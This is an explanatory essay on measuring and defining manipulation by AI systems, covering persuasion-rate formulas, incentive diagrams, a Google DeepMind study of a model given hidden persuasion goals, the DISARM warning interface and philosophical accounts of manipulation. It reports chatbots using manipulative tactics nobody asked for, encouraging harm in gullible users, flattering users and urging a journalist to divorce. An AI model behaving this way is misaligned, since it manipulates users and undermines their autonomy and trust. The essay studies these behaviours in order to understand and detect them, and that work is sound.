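For a chatbot, inaction could mean silence, a neutral answer, or whatever the person would have found with a search engine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists similar options for a feed, including random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no platform. Each gives a different measure of influence, and none is clearly the right one. People might also become more polarised without the feed, so the outcome of inaction isn't necessarily good. Lukes had the same difficulty deciding what people would want if nobody had power over them.

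The best baseline seems to depend on the question. To measure the effect of a company's secret instruction, one can compare the chatbot with and without that instruction, as the basic-income experiment did. To measure the effect of chatbots in general, one needs a comparison group of people who don't use them. The choice of baseline also helps establish who exerted the influence. If two groups differ only in the operator's instruction, the operator caused the effect, whereas comparing two versions of a model tests what its developer changed.

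### Experiments and the persuasion rate

In a randomised experiment, the control group approximates what would have happened without the message. If 20 of 100 people who received the message hold a view and 12 of 100 in the control group do, the message probably persuaded about 8 people, but nobody can tell which 8.

Economists often convert such results into a *persuasion rate*, the measure that Cantoni and colleagues used for the Chinese textbooks. It leaves out people who never received the message or would have acted the same way without it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used it in 2007 to study how Fox News affected voting. The usual formula is

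f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

The y terms are the shares of the treated and control groups who take the action, and the e terms are the shares who receive the message. y₀ is the share who would take the action without the message.

Suppose an employer shows an anti-union film at some workplaces. There, 60 per cent of workers watch it and 46 per cent of all workers vote against the union, compared with 40 per cent at similar workplaces without the film. Only workers who watched the film could have been persuaded by it, so a rise of 6 points overall means a rise of 10 points among watchers. Since 40 per cent of watchers would have voted against the union anyway, only the other 60 per cent could be persuaded, and the film persuaded a sixth of them. The persuasion rate is therefore (0.46 − 0.40) / 0.60 × 1 / 0.60, or about 0.17.

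This assumes that, without the film, the people who watched it would have voted like those who didn't. If only 20 per cent of the watchers would have voted against the union anyway, then 80 per cent were left to persuade, and the true rate is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) shows that the usual formula generally doesn't recover the true rate and often overstates it.

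*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) works through a real case from Italy, where the outcome measured is not voting for Silvio Berlusconi's coalition. The persuasion rate formula gives 0.056/0.6 × 1/0.54, or about 0.17. But the first factor applies only to people near a cut-off whose exposure depended on which side of it they fell, while the second applies to a wider group. The result is therefore not the persuasion rate of any actual group of voters.

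Exposure can be hard to measure too. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how political messages that blame someone affect donations. The same donation data imply a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent if the messages reached everyone they could have, and about 9.45 per cent if they reached only a tenth of those people.

### Measuring later effects, beliefs and wants

To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question both the treated group and the control group again. Suppose the treated group averages 62 and the control group 53 right after a conversation, and a month later they average 58 and 55. The effect has fallen from 9 points to 3, although the treated group's average dropped by only 4.

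Ethical obligations can complicate such follow-ups. Researchers who have misled people should tell them so promptly, but any later survey then measures the effects of both the correction and the original influence.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow, in *Persuasion*, treat changes in belief and changes in want separately. To tell them apart in the union case, researchers could ask both the treated group and a control group three questions:

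- How likely is the union to succeed?
- How much would its success be worth to you?
- Would you join if you knew that its chance of success was 50 per cent?

If only the first answer differs between the groups, the influence has changed a belief. If the second and third differ, it has probably changed a want. But the answers may not be independent. Someone who has lost interest in the union may understate its chances to justify staying out. Paying people for accurate predictions would make this less likely, but there is no similar way to check what someone says they value.

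### Diagrams of a system's incentives

Experiments measure influence after it has happened. A *causal influence diagram* can show in advance whether a system has something to gain by influencing people. It has three kinds of node: the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the score the system tries to raise. Arrows show what affects what. For a feed that counts clicks over several days, part of the diagram is:

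post shown today → reader's state of mind tomorrow → clicks tomorrow → total score

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the reader's state of mind because a path runs from the system's decision through that state of mind to the score. Scoring the system only on today's clicks removes the path through tomorrow's state of mind. Designers can also remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do or by heavily penalising influence. They can instead hide the incentive by training the system on a deliberately false model of the world in which posts don't affect readers.

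A diagram can miss influence that is only a side effect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Suppose an AI assistant is scored throughout by the original Derek's judgement. His later feelings don't affect the score, so the assistant gains nothing from changing them. But it still scores best by encouraging him to become a poet, which changes them as a side effect. The comparison with inaction detects this change even if the diagram misses it.

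It can also be unclear which nodes to draw, for example whether a reader's beliefs and wants should be separate nodes. A diagram of the score alone leaves out the training data, and a language model can learn manipulation by imitating manipulative people in that data.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An incentive is one of four features that Carroll and colleagues used in 2023 to describe manipulation by AI. People disagree about which of these features a definition of manipulation should require, but each can be investigated separately.

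| Feature | What to find out | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether changing people raises the system's score | A causal diagram of its training | Systems don't always act on their incentives |
| Intent | Whether the system plans around its effects on people | Whether it changes tactics when the old ones stop working | It may have learned the pattern without planning |
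| Covertness | Whether people are unaware of how it is influencing them | Their answers, and how well they can predict its behaviour | Asking about influence can itself raise suspicion |
| Harm | Whether people are worse off than they would have been | A comparison with people who did not use the system | Someone must decide what counts as worse |

A system has "intent" in this sense if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One proposed test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. The chatbot that encouraged harm only in gullible users is some evidence of this kind, since its behaviour depended on whether manipulation would be rewarded. But it may just have learned which replies earn high ratings from which users. Stricter definitions require that the system expected its action to do at least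 as well as the alternatives, which can't be tested without access to its internal model of the world.

To measure covertness, researchers can ask people whether something tried to influence them, but people tend to say yes. A control group largely solves this problem. Both groups answer the same question, as in the basic-income experiment, and only the difference between their answers counts.

Harm is the hardest to measure. One suggestion is to ask people in advance how they would like to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. They would then be asked afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval given in advance is better evidence than approval given afterwards, as Bob's case showed.

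### Google DeepMind's study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure manipulation by an AI model. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

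The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third, a control group, read information cards that also favoured one side.

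Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, either had at least five exchanges with the model or read the cards, and then rated their view again. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with milder side effects.

The researchers then offered them ways to act on their views with their own bonus money. They could donate to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments, or give up money for a trial of the supplement. The shares of people who responded in each way were:

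| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched to the favoured side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened an existing view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the favoured fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened an existing preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
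| Health: switched to the favoured supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened an existing preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first two rows for each subject cover different people. Those who initially opposed the favoured side could switch, while those who were neutral or already leaned towards it could strengthen their view. A view counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

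The model clearly changed what people said about policy and finance. The evidence that it changed what they did with money is weaker, since only the finance result was statistically significant. In the finance case, people were backing their own final choice of investments, whichever fund the model had favoured, so the result may reflect greater confidence more than obedience. People who talked with the model about policy were more willing to sign a petition (39 to 40 per cent, against 34 per cent with the cards).

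On health, by contrast, people who already leaned towards the favoured supplement, or were neutral, were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking with the model that had only a hidden goal than after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it stick closely to its instructions on health, and participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

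These results depend heavily on the baseline. Relative to the cards, the model was far more effective in finance than in health. Yet when it was told to manipulate, 59 per cent of people strengthened their preference in health and only 49 per cent in finance. Much of the model's apparent advantage in finance comes from the weakness of the finance cards. And since every control group read one-sided material, none of these figures compares the model's influence with showing people nothing.

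India's results also differed significantly from those of the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because these comparisons pooled the experimental groups, they show that people in some countries change their views or part with money more readily, not that the AI has more influence there.

### How often a model tries, and how often it succeeds

The researchers measured the model's *propensity* to manipulate by counting its replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. The cues come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which separates the harm of being manipulated at all from the harm of what the person then does. Propensity measures the first harm, and *efficacy*, the share of people who change, roughly indicates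 the second.

In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. A model can therefore use manipulative tactics that nobody asked for. But the model told to use cues was not significantly more persuasive about policy than the model with only a hidden goal. In the finance and health experiments, the instruction did increase some of the changes in belief, but the researchers did not count cues there.

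Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

If cues do so little, most of the persuasion presumably came from something else, such as supplying facts, which made models persuasive in the British experiments. Efficacy in this study therefore measures persuasion of every kind. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. To isolate a tactic's effect, researchers would have to add it to some conversations at random and keep everything else the same.

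### AI judges, simulated users and invented stakes

Another language model did the counting. This AI judge agreed with experts on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but with ordinary people's labels on only 57.3 per cent of difficult ones. The human raters were also a weak standard for checking the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with laypeople.

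Such errors matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose 4 per cent of replies contain a cue, and the judge catches 94 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The measured rate would be about 8.6 per cent, more than twice the true one. Comparing two models or two instructions is safer than relying on a single rate, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes about both.

Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, and researchers can expose them to manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. But when language models played the participants, the share of replies with cues rose to 64.5 per cent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent without, over twice the rates with real people. The researchers think this is because simulated users behave differently in conversation. Simulations may help find tactics a model could use, but they are a poor guide to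 how often it will use them. They also can't show whether a real person would change their mind.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements in the study were invented, and participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window to check them. This protected people from real losses, but it also removed defences they would normally have, such as looking up a supplement, asking a doctor or remembering how it worked last time. A real manipulator, however, could spend months on one person, so it isn't clear whether the study overstates or understates the danger.

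### What people notice for themselves

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people can recognise manipulation while it is happening. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a secret harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled manipulative replies and let users see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

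People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. People who saw no warnings rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those who did. The unwarned group rated the bias of its advice at 4.30 out of 7, near the middle of the scale, so some of them may have sensed a slant without suspecting a motive.

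People can notice cruder manipulation. In earlier interviews, participants often recognised what a first version of the chatbot was doing, so the researchers made it subtler. One participant had felt that it was pushing them but "didn't know how". Even with DISARM's help, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages but disputed its claims in 28.4 per cent, so people can apparently resist an argument without working out why someone is making it.

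The warnings were accurate because DISARM had access to the chatbot's plan, which named the tactic and aim of each reply. A real product would have to infer these from the conversation, which proved very difficult. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

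Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they had just been told that the chatbot was manipulating them. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether people would start to ignore the warnings after a few weeks. The researchers also didn't show the warnings to people using an honest chatbot. Many warnings would be false alarms with a detector as unreliable as the one they tested, and people might reject good advice as readily as bad.

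## What makes influence manipulative, and why that is wrong

The researchers who labelled the chatbot's replies in the DISARM study often disagreed about which ones were manipulative. Philosophers disagree about this too, and not only in borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates two questions: how to tell which influences are manipulative, and what is wrong with them. Any definition has to deal with cases like these:

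- A father thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there on holiday. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.
- A teenager nags a parent for a new phone until the parent gives in.
- A surgeon tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, because patients are then more likely to agree to it.
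- An employer gives workers a brochure about unions in which every statement is true and discouraging.

### Everything between coercion and rational persuasion

The simplest definition is that manipulation is any influence other than coercion and rational persuasion. This covers all four cases, provided that one-sided facts don't count as rational persuasion. But it also covers dressing up for an interview, wearing cologne on a date, and showing smokers a photograph of a diseased lung. Paying someone is neither a threat nor an argument, so wages would be manipulation too. If manipulation is also always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only acceptable influence, which hardly anyone believes.

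One option is to keep the broad definition and give up the claim that manipulation is wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use it all the time to put each other at ease. But people who complain that someone manipulated them usually mean something worse. Another option is to define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects that calling something manipulative would then no longer help explain why it is wrong. He seems to be right, since telling someone that a sales tactic is wrongful doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

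Most philosophers therefore look for a feature that the bad cases have and the cologne lacks. None of the main candidates fits all four cases neatly:

| What makes influence manipulative | Guilt trip | Nagging | Survival rate | Brochure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reasoning altogether | No | No | No | No |
| It is hidden | No, if done openly | No | Yes | Yes, if workers don't notice the selection |
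| It tricks people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion | If the guilt is excessive | No | If the operation seems safer than it is | Yes |
| It applies pressure short of coercion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It disregards whether the method shows people their reasons | Probably | Yes | Depends on the surgeon's motive | Depends on the employer's motive |

### Bypassing reason

Few influences involve no reasoning at all, though people often say that manipulation bypasses reason. The daughter thinks about her parents' fear, and the workers draw conclusions from the brochure. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example of bypassing reason if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making someone buy a drink.

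A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulative, which again includes the examples of the cologne and the diseased lung. It could be narrowed to irrational appeals to emotion, since emotions can be rational, as anger at an injustice is. But this would still require a way to tell which appeals are irrational, which was the original problem.

Manipulators may even need their targets to reason well. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) discuss Moti Gorin's example of a politician who learns that voters care about the environment and gives them good arguments for protecting it, although she does not care about it herself. They think she manipulates the voters because she merely uses them. This is debatable, since her arguments are sound and the voters may get what they want. Massimo Renzo makes the point better by arguing that manipulators exploit people's ability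 to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The brochure fits his account well, because it would not affect workers who ignored evidence.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

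This account explains why manipulation differs from threats and arguments, both of which people normally recognise. It also explains why people who later discover they were manipulated feel tricked. It fits the surgeon example well, since few patients realise that different wording might have changed their decision.

The guilt trip is a counterexample, because the daughter may know exactly what her father is doing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds another of Gorin's cases, in which someone competes with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. The rival openly tries to cause a relapse by drinking in front of the alcoholic, offering them drinks and praising drunkenness. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. They argue that people who see an influence can take it into account like any other. But the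 rival isn't trying to hide anything, and knowing about a temptation doesn't always make it easier to resist.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a target can stop it from being manipulation by noticing it. That view could encourage governments to teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. This objection is weaker, because Susser and colleagues can say that a manipulator whose target notices the trick has still attempted manipulation, just as a burglar who runs from an alarm has attempted burglary. The open cases are harder for them because nobody tried to hide anything.

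### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates both a belief and an emotion by making Othello falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful and provoking him to murderous jealousy.

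On this account, someone can manipulate people using only true statements. The employer prints only discouraging facts to make workers think the union's chances are worse than they are.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle used the influencer's own standards. The father in the first case sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel very guilty, so by his standards the emotion is not faulty and he is not manipulating her. Others prefer an objective standard, under which he manipulates her if the guilt is out of proportion. But an adviser who gives bad advice in good faith might then count as a manipulator.

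It is also unclear whether a plain lie is manipulation. Susser and colleagues think it is. Todd imagines a man who sends travellers to Minsk by falsely telling them that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk. Todd thinks the travellers would feel duped but probably not manipulated, perhaps because the trick requires no special knowledge of their situation or psychology. If that is right, a chatbot that works out what a user fears is more clearly manipulative than a brochure printed for everyone.

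### Pressure

The nagging teenager deceives nobody, so trickery does not explain why nagging is manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a similar case, in which a patient doubts that a drug is the best choice but takes it because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The doctor has made it awkward to say no, without coercing the patient. Most philosophers who discuss this kind of pressure think it is only one form of manipulation, and it does not account for the examples of the survival rate and the brochure.

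In the expected-utility model, nagging changes the payoffs by making refusal more unpleasant, while the brochure changes what workers believe. Manipulation is not a type of preference-shaping, because some of it works like mild coercion. And much preference-shaping, such as honest argument, is not manipulative.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover all four cases, but it wouldn't explain why two such different things share a name. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their better judgement.

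This may not be true of all pressure. Suppose buying the phone is worth −5 to the parent, and refusing is worth 0 without more nagging but −8 with it. If refusing means more nagging, buying the phone is the sensible choice. The parent has made no mistake, yet the teenager still seems to have manipulated them. Noggle could reply that parents who give in usually think too much about the next ten minutes and too little about the nagging they are encouraging. That is often true, but not necessarily of every parent.

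### Carelessness

Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead of the effect on the target. On this account, someone manipulates a person if they

- aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by some method; and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for it.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk describes this as indifference. Klenk's earlier term was carelessness, but that word suggests someone lazy, and a manipulator like Iago plans every step.

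To apply the definition, one can ask whether the influencer would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. A surgeon who says "90 per cent survive" is not manipulating patients if she chose the phrase because they find it easiest to understand, but she is if she chose it only because more patients then sign the consent form. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the company would send them even if they revealed no reasons, just to keep people using the app.

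This definition covers much of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this, because on this view manipulation is not always wrong, but the definition then gives little guidance about which manipulation to object to. It may also be too narrow. Suppose the brochure's writer sincerely opposes unions and wants workers to understand their real drawbacks, but leaves out the benefits. Taken literally, the definition doesn't cover this writer, because it mentions only reasons for the choice the influencer wants, and the writer cares a great deal about showing workers those reasons. The workers are still as misled as they would be if the writer were a cynic.

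### Doing without a definition

Perhaps manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman thinks people call something manipulative because of a mixture of features, such as deception, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen has a similar view and is still debating the matter with Noggle in the Journal of Practical Ethics. Jongepier and Klenk compare manipulation to mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly what separates a mountain from a hill.

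This view fits the four cases best. It implies, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, that there may be no single moral reason against all manipulation. Barnhill's practical suggestion is to find the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. Researchers who count particular cues, such as false urgency, already work roughly this way.

### Nudges

The surgeon's choice of words is what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a deliberate but non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. Both ways of stating the risk imply the same probability of death, so any difference in how patients respond is due to the wording.

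Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately choosing a frame isn't manipulative, because some frame is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one of the figures first, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

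The reply shows that an influence can be unavoidable without every deliberate use of it being acceptable, but not that deliberate framing is wrong. A surgeon who knows about framing effects has no perfectly neutral wording, since even giving both figures requires choosing which comes first. But the surgeon can still choose the wording that patients understand best instead of the wording that gets them to agree.

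Susser and colleagues distinguish nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit or correct people's weaknesses. They think a nutrition label is not manipulative, while putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, though it may be justified. The difference is one of degree, because a label also steers people by drawing their attention to health instead of taste.

### Why manipulation is wrong

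Manipulation often harms people, who may buy things they don't need or stay with someone who abuses them. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can't be the only thing wrong with it. Suppose a surgeon chooses words to get a patient to agree to an operation, and the operation saves the patient's life. The patient could still object on learning why the surgeon chose those words.

Many philosophers think the deeper problem is a loss of autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation, even by someone who means well, can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen or to act for reasons that are not really their own. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly vanished would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them.

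Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and would not always want to be free of manipulation, which plays a part in falling in love. Manipulation can also support a person's own decision, as when a friend manipulates a woman into not going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. The friend is probably doing the right thing, but helping her without manipulation would be better. If so, either her temporary loss of autonomy matters even though she gains autonomy overall, or manipulating her is also wrong for another reason.

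One possibility is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Renzo adds that the manipulator uses the target's own reasoning as a tool. This explains what is objectionable about the friend's help, since the friend imposes a goal on the woman even if the woman already has that goal. It explains less well why cologne is harmless, because someone who wears it is also trying to produce a reaction without giving a reason, though people who agree to a date at least know to expect it.

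Manipulation can also undermine consent. Doctors need a patient's permission to operate, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is not valid. This may be the most serious wrong in the surgeon's case, because the operation itself would then lack valid consent. But consent based on accurate information does not seem invalid just because a different wording might have led the patient to refuse. By that standard, almost no consent would be valid. Consent also has little to do with cases like the guilt trip, where nobody needs the daughter's permission.

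Sophie Gibert goes further and denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. Such a right is fairly easy to find in the surgeon's case but harder to find in the father's. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which may help here. Patients rely on surgeons for impartial advice in a way that customers don't rely on salespeople, so the same slanted sentence can be worse from a surgeon.

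These explanations are compatible, and different cases seem to need different ones.

### Compared with threats and payments

Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with people's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A worker who faces a penalty for joining the union knows what the employer has done. They can resent it, report it, and join once the threat has gone. A worker misled by an employer's one-sided brochure may not know there is anything to resist. Manipulation can therefore be harder to undo, but this doesn't make it worse in general, since holding a gun to someone's head is worse than giving them such a brochure.

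Paying people to comply does not usually interfere with their judgement. A worker offered a bonus for staying out of a union can compare it with what membership is worth, ask for more, or refuse. When such a payment is wrong, it is normally for another reason. The payer may be exploiting poverty, like the employer in Zimmerman's island example, or buying something that should not be for sale, such as a vote. Both are wrong even if the person fully understands the offer.

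### When manipulation may be justified

Suppose an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it. Few people would call this wrong overall, but people might still disagree about whether it is wrong to any degree. If manipulation is always somewhat wrong, the interrogator would have a reason to avoid it if another method worked equally well. If the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply to the terrorist, the interrogator would have no such reason.

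In Marcia Baron's view, a bluff in a card game is not wrong at all, because the players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Elsewhere, manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. This seems the most plausible position, although it leaves people to judge how large the benefit must be.

Who has power may also matter. Children, prisoners and women who could not act openly have sometimes manipulated others because they had no other way to get what they needed. This at least partly excuses them, and a large company does not have that excuse.

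Disapproving of someone's choice is not a good reason to suspect manipulation. Sarah Skwire accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of contempt for poorer consumers, because the two economists treat some purchases as so irrational that only manipulation could explain them. Her objection is much like Polsby's complaint about false consciousness.

### Manipulation without intent

Baron argues that manipulation involves some kind of intention, because it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that one hadn't meant to. But she thinks it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it, even without realising this. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

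AI systems raise the same problem more sharply. An algorithm might test different notifications and keep whichever ones hold people's attention, including some we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The model that learned to encourage harm in gullible users is a similar case. One could say that manipulation requires no intention, that these systems do not manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense.

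The definitions also disagree about particular cases. Bing's chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and encouraged him to divorce his wife, which Krook (2025) counts as manipulation in *Manipulation and the AI Act*. Roose could read everything the chatbot wrote, so the influence was not hidden in any obvious way. Defining manipulation as trickery fits the case better, because the chatbot's declaration of love was presumably false, but Noggle's 1996 account also requires an attempt to mislead.

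Klenk's account might avoid the question of whether a machine has intentions, since a system that only maximises clicks is indifferent to people's reasons. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most could not understand causes. This argument is less convincing now that language models readily explain their advice, but a model may have learned to give reasons only because doing so raises its ratings.

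Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also suggests looking at the person influenced. Othello's jealousy, for example, would be the same if Iago were a machine. On this view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source of the influence is like. This would explain how someone can be a victim of manipulation without a manipulator. But "in the right way" is vague. A worker might misjudge a union's prospects because an unjust school system never taught them to read accounts, and few people would call that manipulation.

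The clearest case involving designers and operators is a company that secretly tells its chatbot to argue for a policy. The company intends to influence people covertly, so on the hidden-influence account it is trying to manipulate them, whether or not the chatbot intends anything.

It is harder to say who is manipulating when an operator only tells a model to win support for a policy and the model finds manipulative tactics by itself, as Google DeepMind's model did. A strict intention requirement might imply that nobody manipulated anyone, because the operator did not choose the tactics and the model may have no intentions. Baron's account avoids this result because the operator wanted to change people's minds and may have been reckless about how the model would do it.

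A developer who trains a model on users' ratings may not want to change anyone's mind. A chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* treats manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon that no individual intended. But the developer can still be at fault for not taking enough care to prevent it. Lukes applies a similar test to the drug company, which could have checked for the danger. Since the GPT-4o update, developers have had good reason to know that training on approval can produce flattery. A developer who trained on approval again without checking for flattery would be responsible for the result, even if nobody at the company wanted it.

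## When it is legitimate to change beliefs and wants

Even if a developer checks its chatbot for flattery, the chatbot will still change the people who use it, as any good teacher, therapist or friend does. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people even seek out persuasion when they want help to learn a skill or lose weight. A ban on influence would therefore forbid too much. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes, which leaves the problem of telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

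### Earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. If its training rewarded her later satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries until she was happy to eat badly. She would be truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

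One might trust the later self to judge the change, since it has more experience. Thaler and Sunstein do this when they test a nudge by whether people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses nudges that change people's values. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a childless life into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government pushed them towards something they didn't want, knowing they would come to want it.

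In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, but the risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has more than any other she might have had and will be glad she went ahead, but that is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

Trusting the earlier self also has problems. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants to become a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and once he was a poet he would score every further step at −10. Neither self has made an obvious mistake, and each has a reason to reject the other's judgment. The earlier Derek can say that he never asked to be happy and that the poet has forgotten what matters, while the poet can say that the earlier Derek didn't know what he was asking for.

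The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that many important choices involve transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Prospective parents don't know what utility (u in the expected-utility formula) they would assign to parenthood, and having a child will change the utilities they assign.

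Critics reply that people can learn a lot about parenthood by helping to raise a much younger sibling. They also argue that if everyone who looks into a mystery box is pleased they did, it is rational to look, even if nobody can describe what is inside. Paul answers that someone who relies on such reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like for them. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that people may be happy with a life-changing choice whichever way they decide, in which case their later approval can't show which option was better.

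The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work at changing their own values. Someone may take a music appreciation class because they suspect classical music is worth loving, though they can't yet hear why. Only people who already love the music fully understand the reason to love it, so the student has to act on a partial understanding. The student's earlier self is trying to become the later one, so the two don't conflict. The person the government nudged into adopting had no such aim. But not every legitimate change requires aspiration, since children learn to share before they see any point in it, and people fall in love without planning to.

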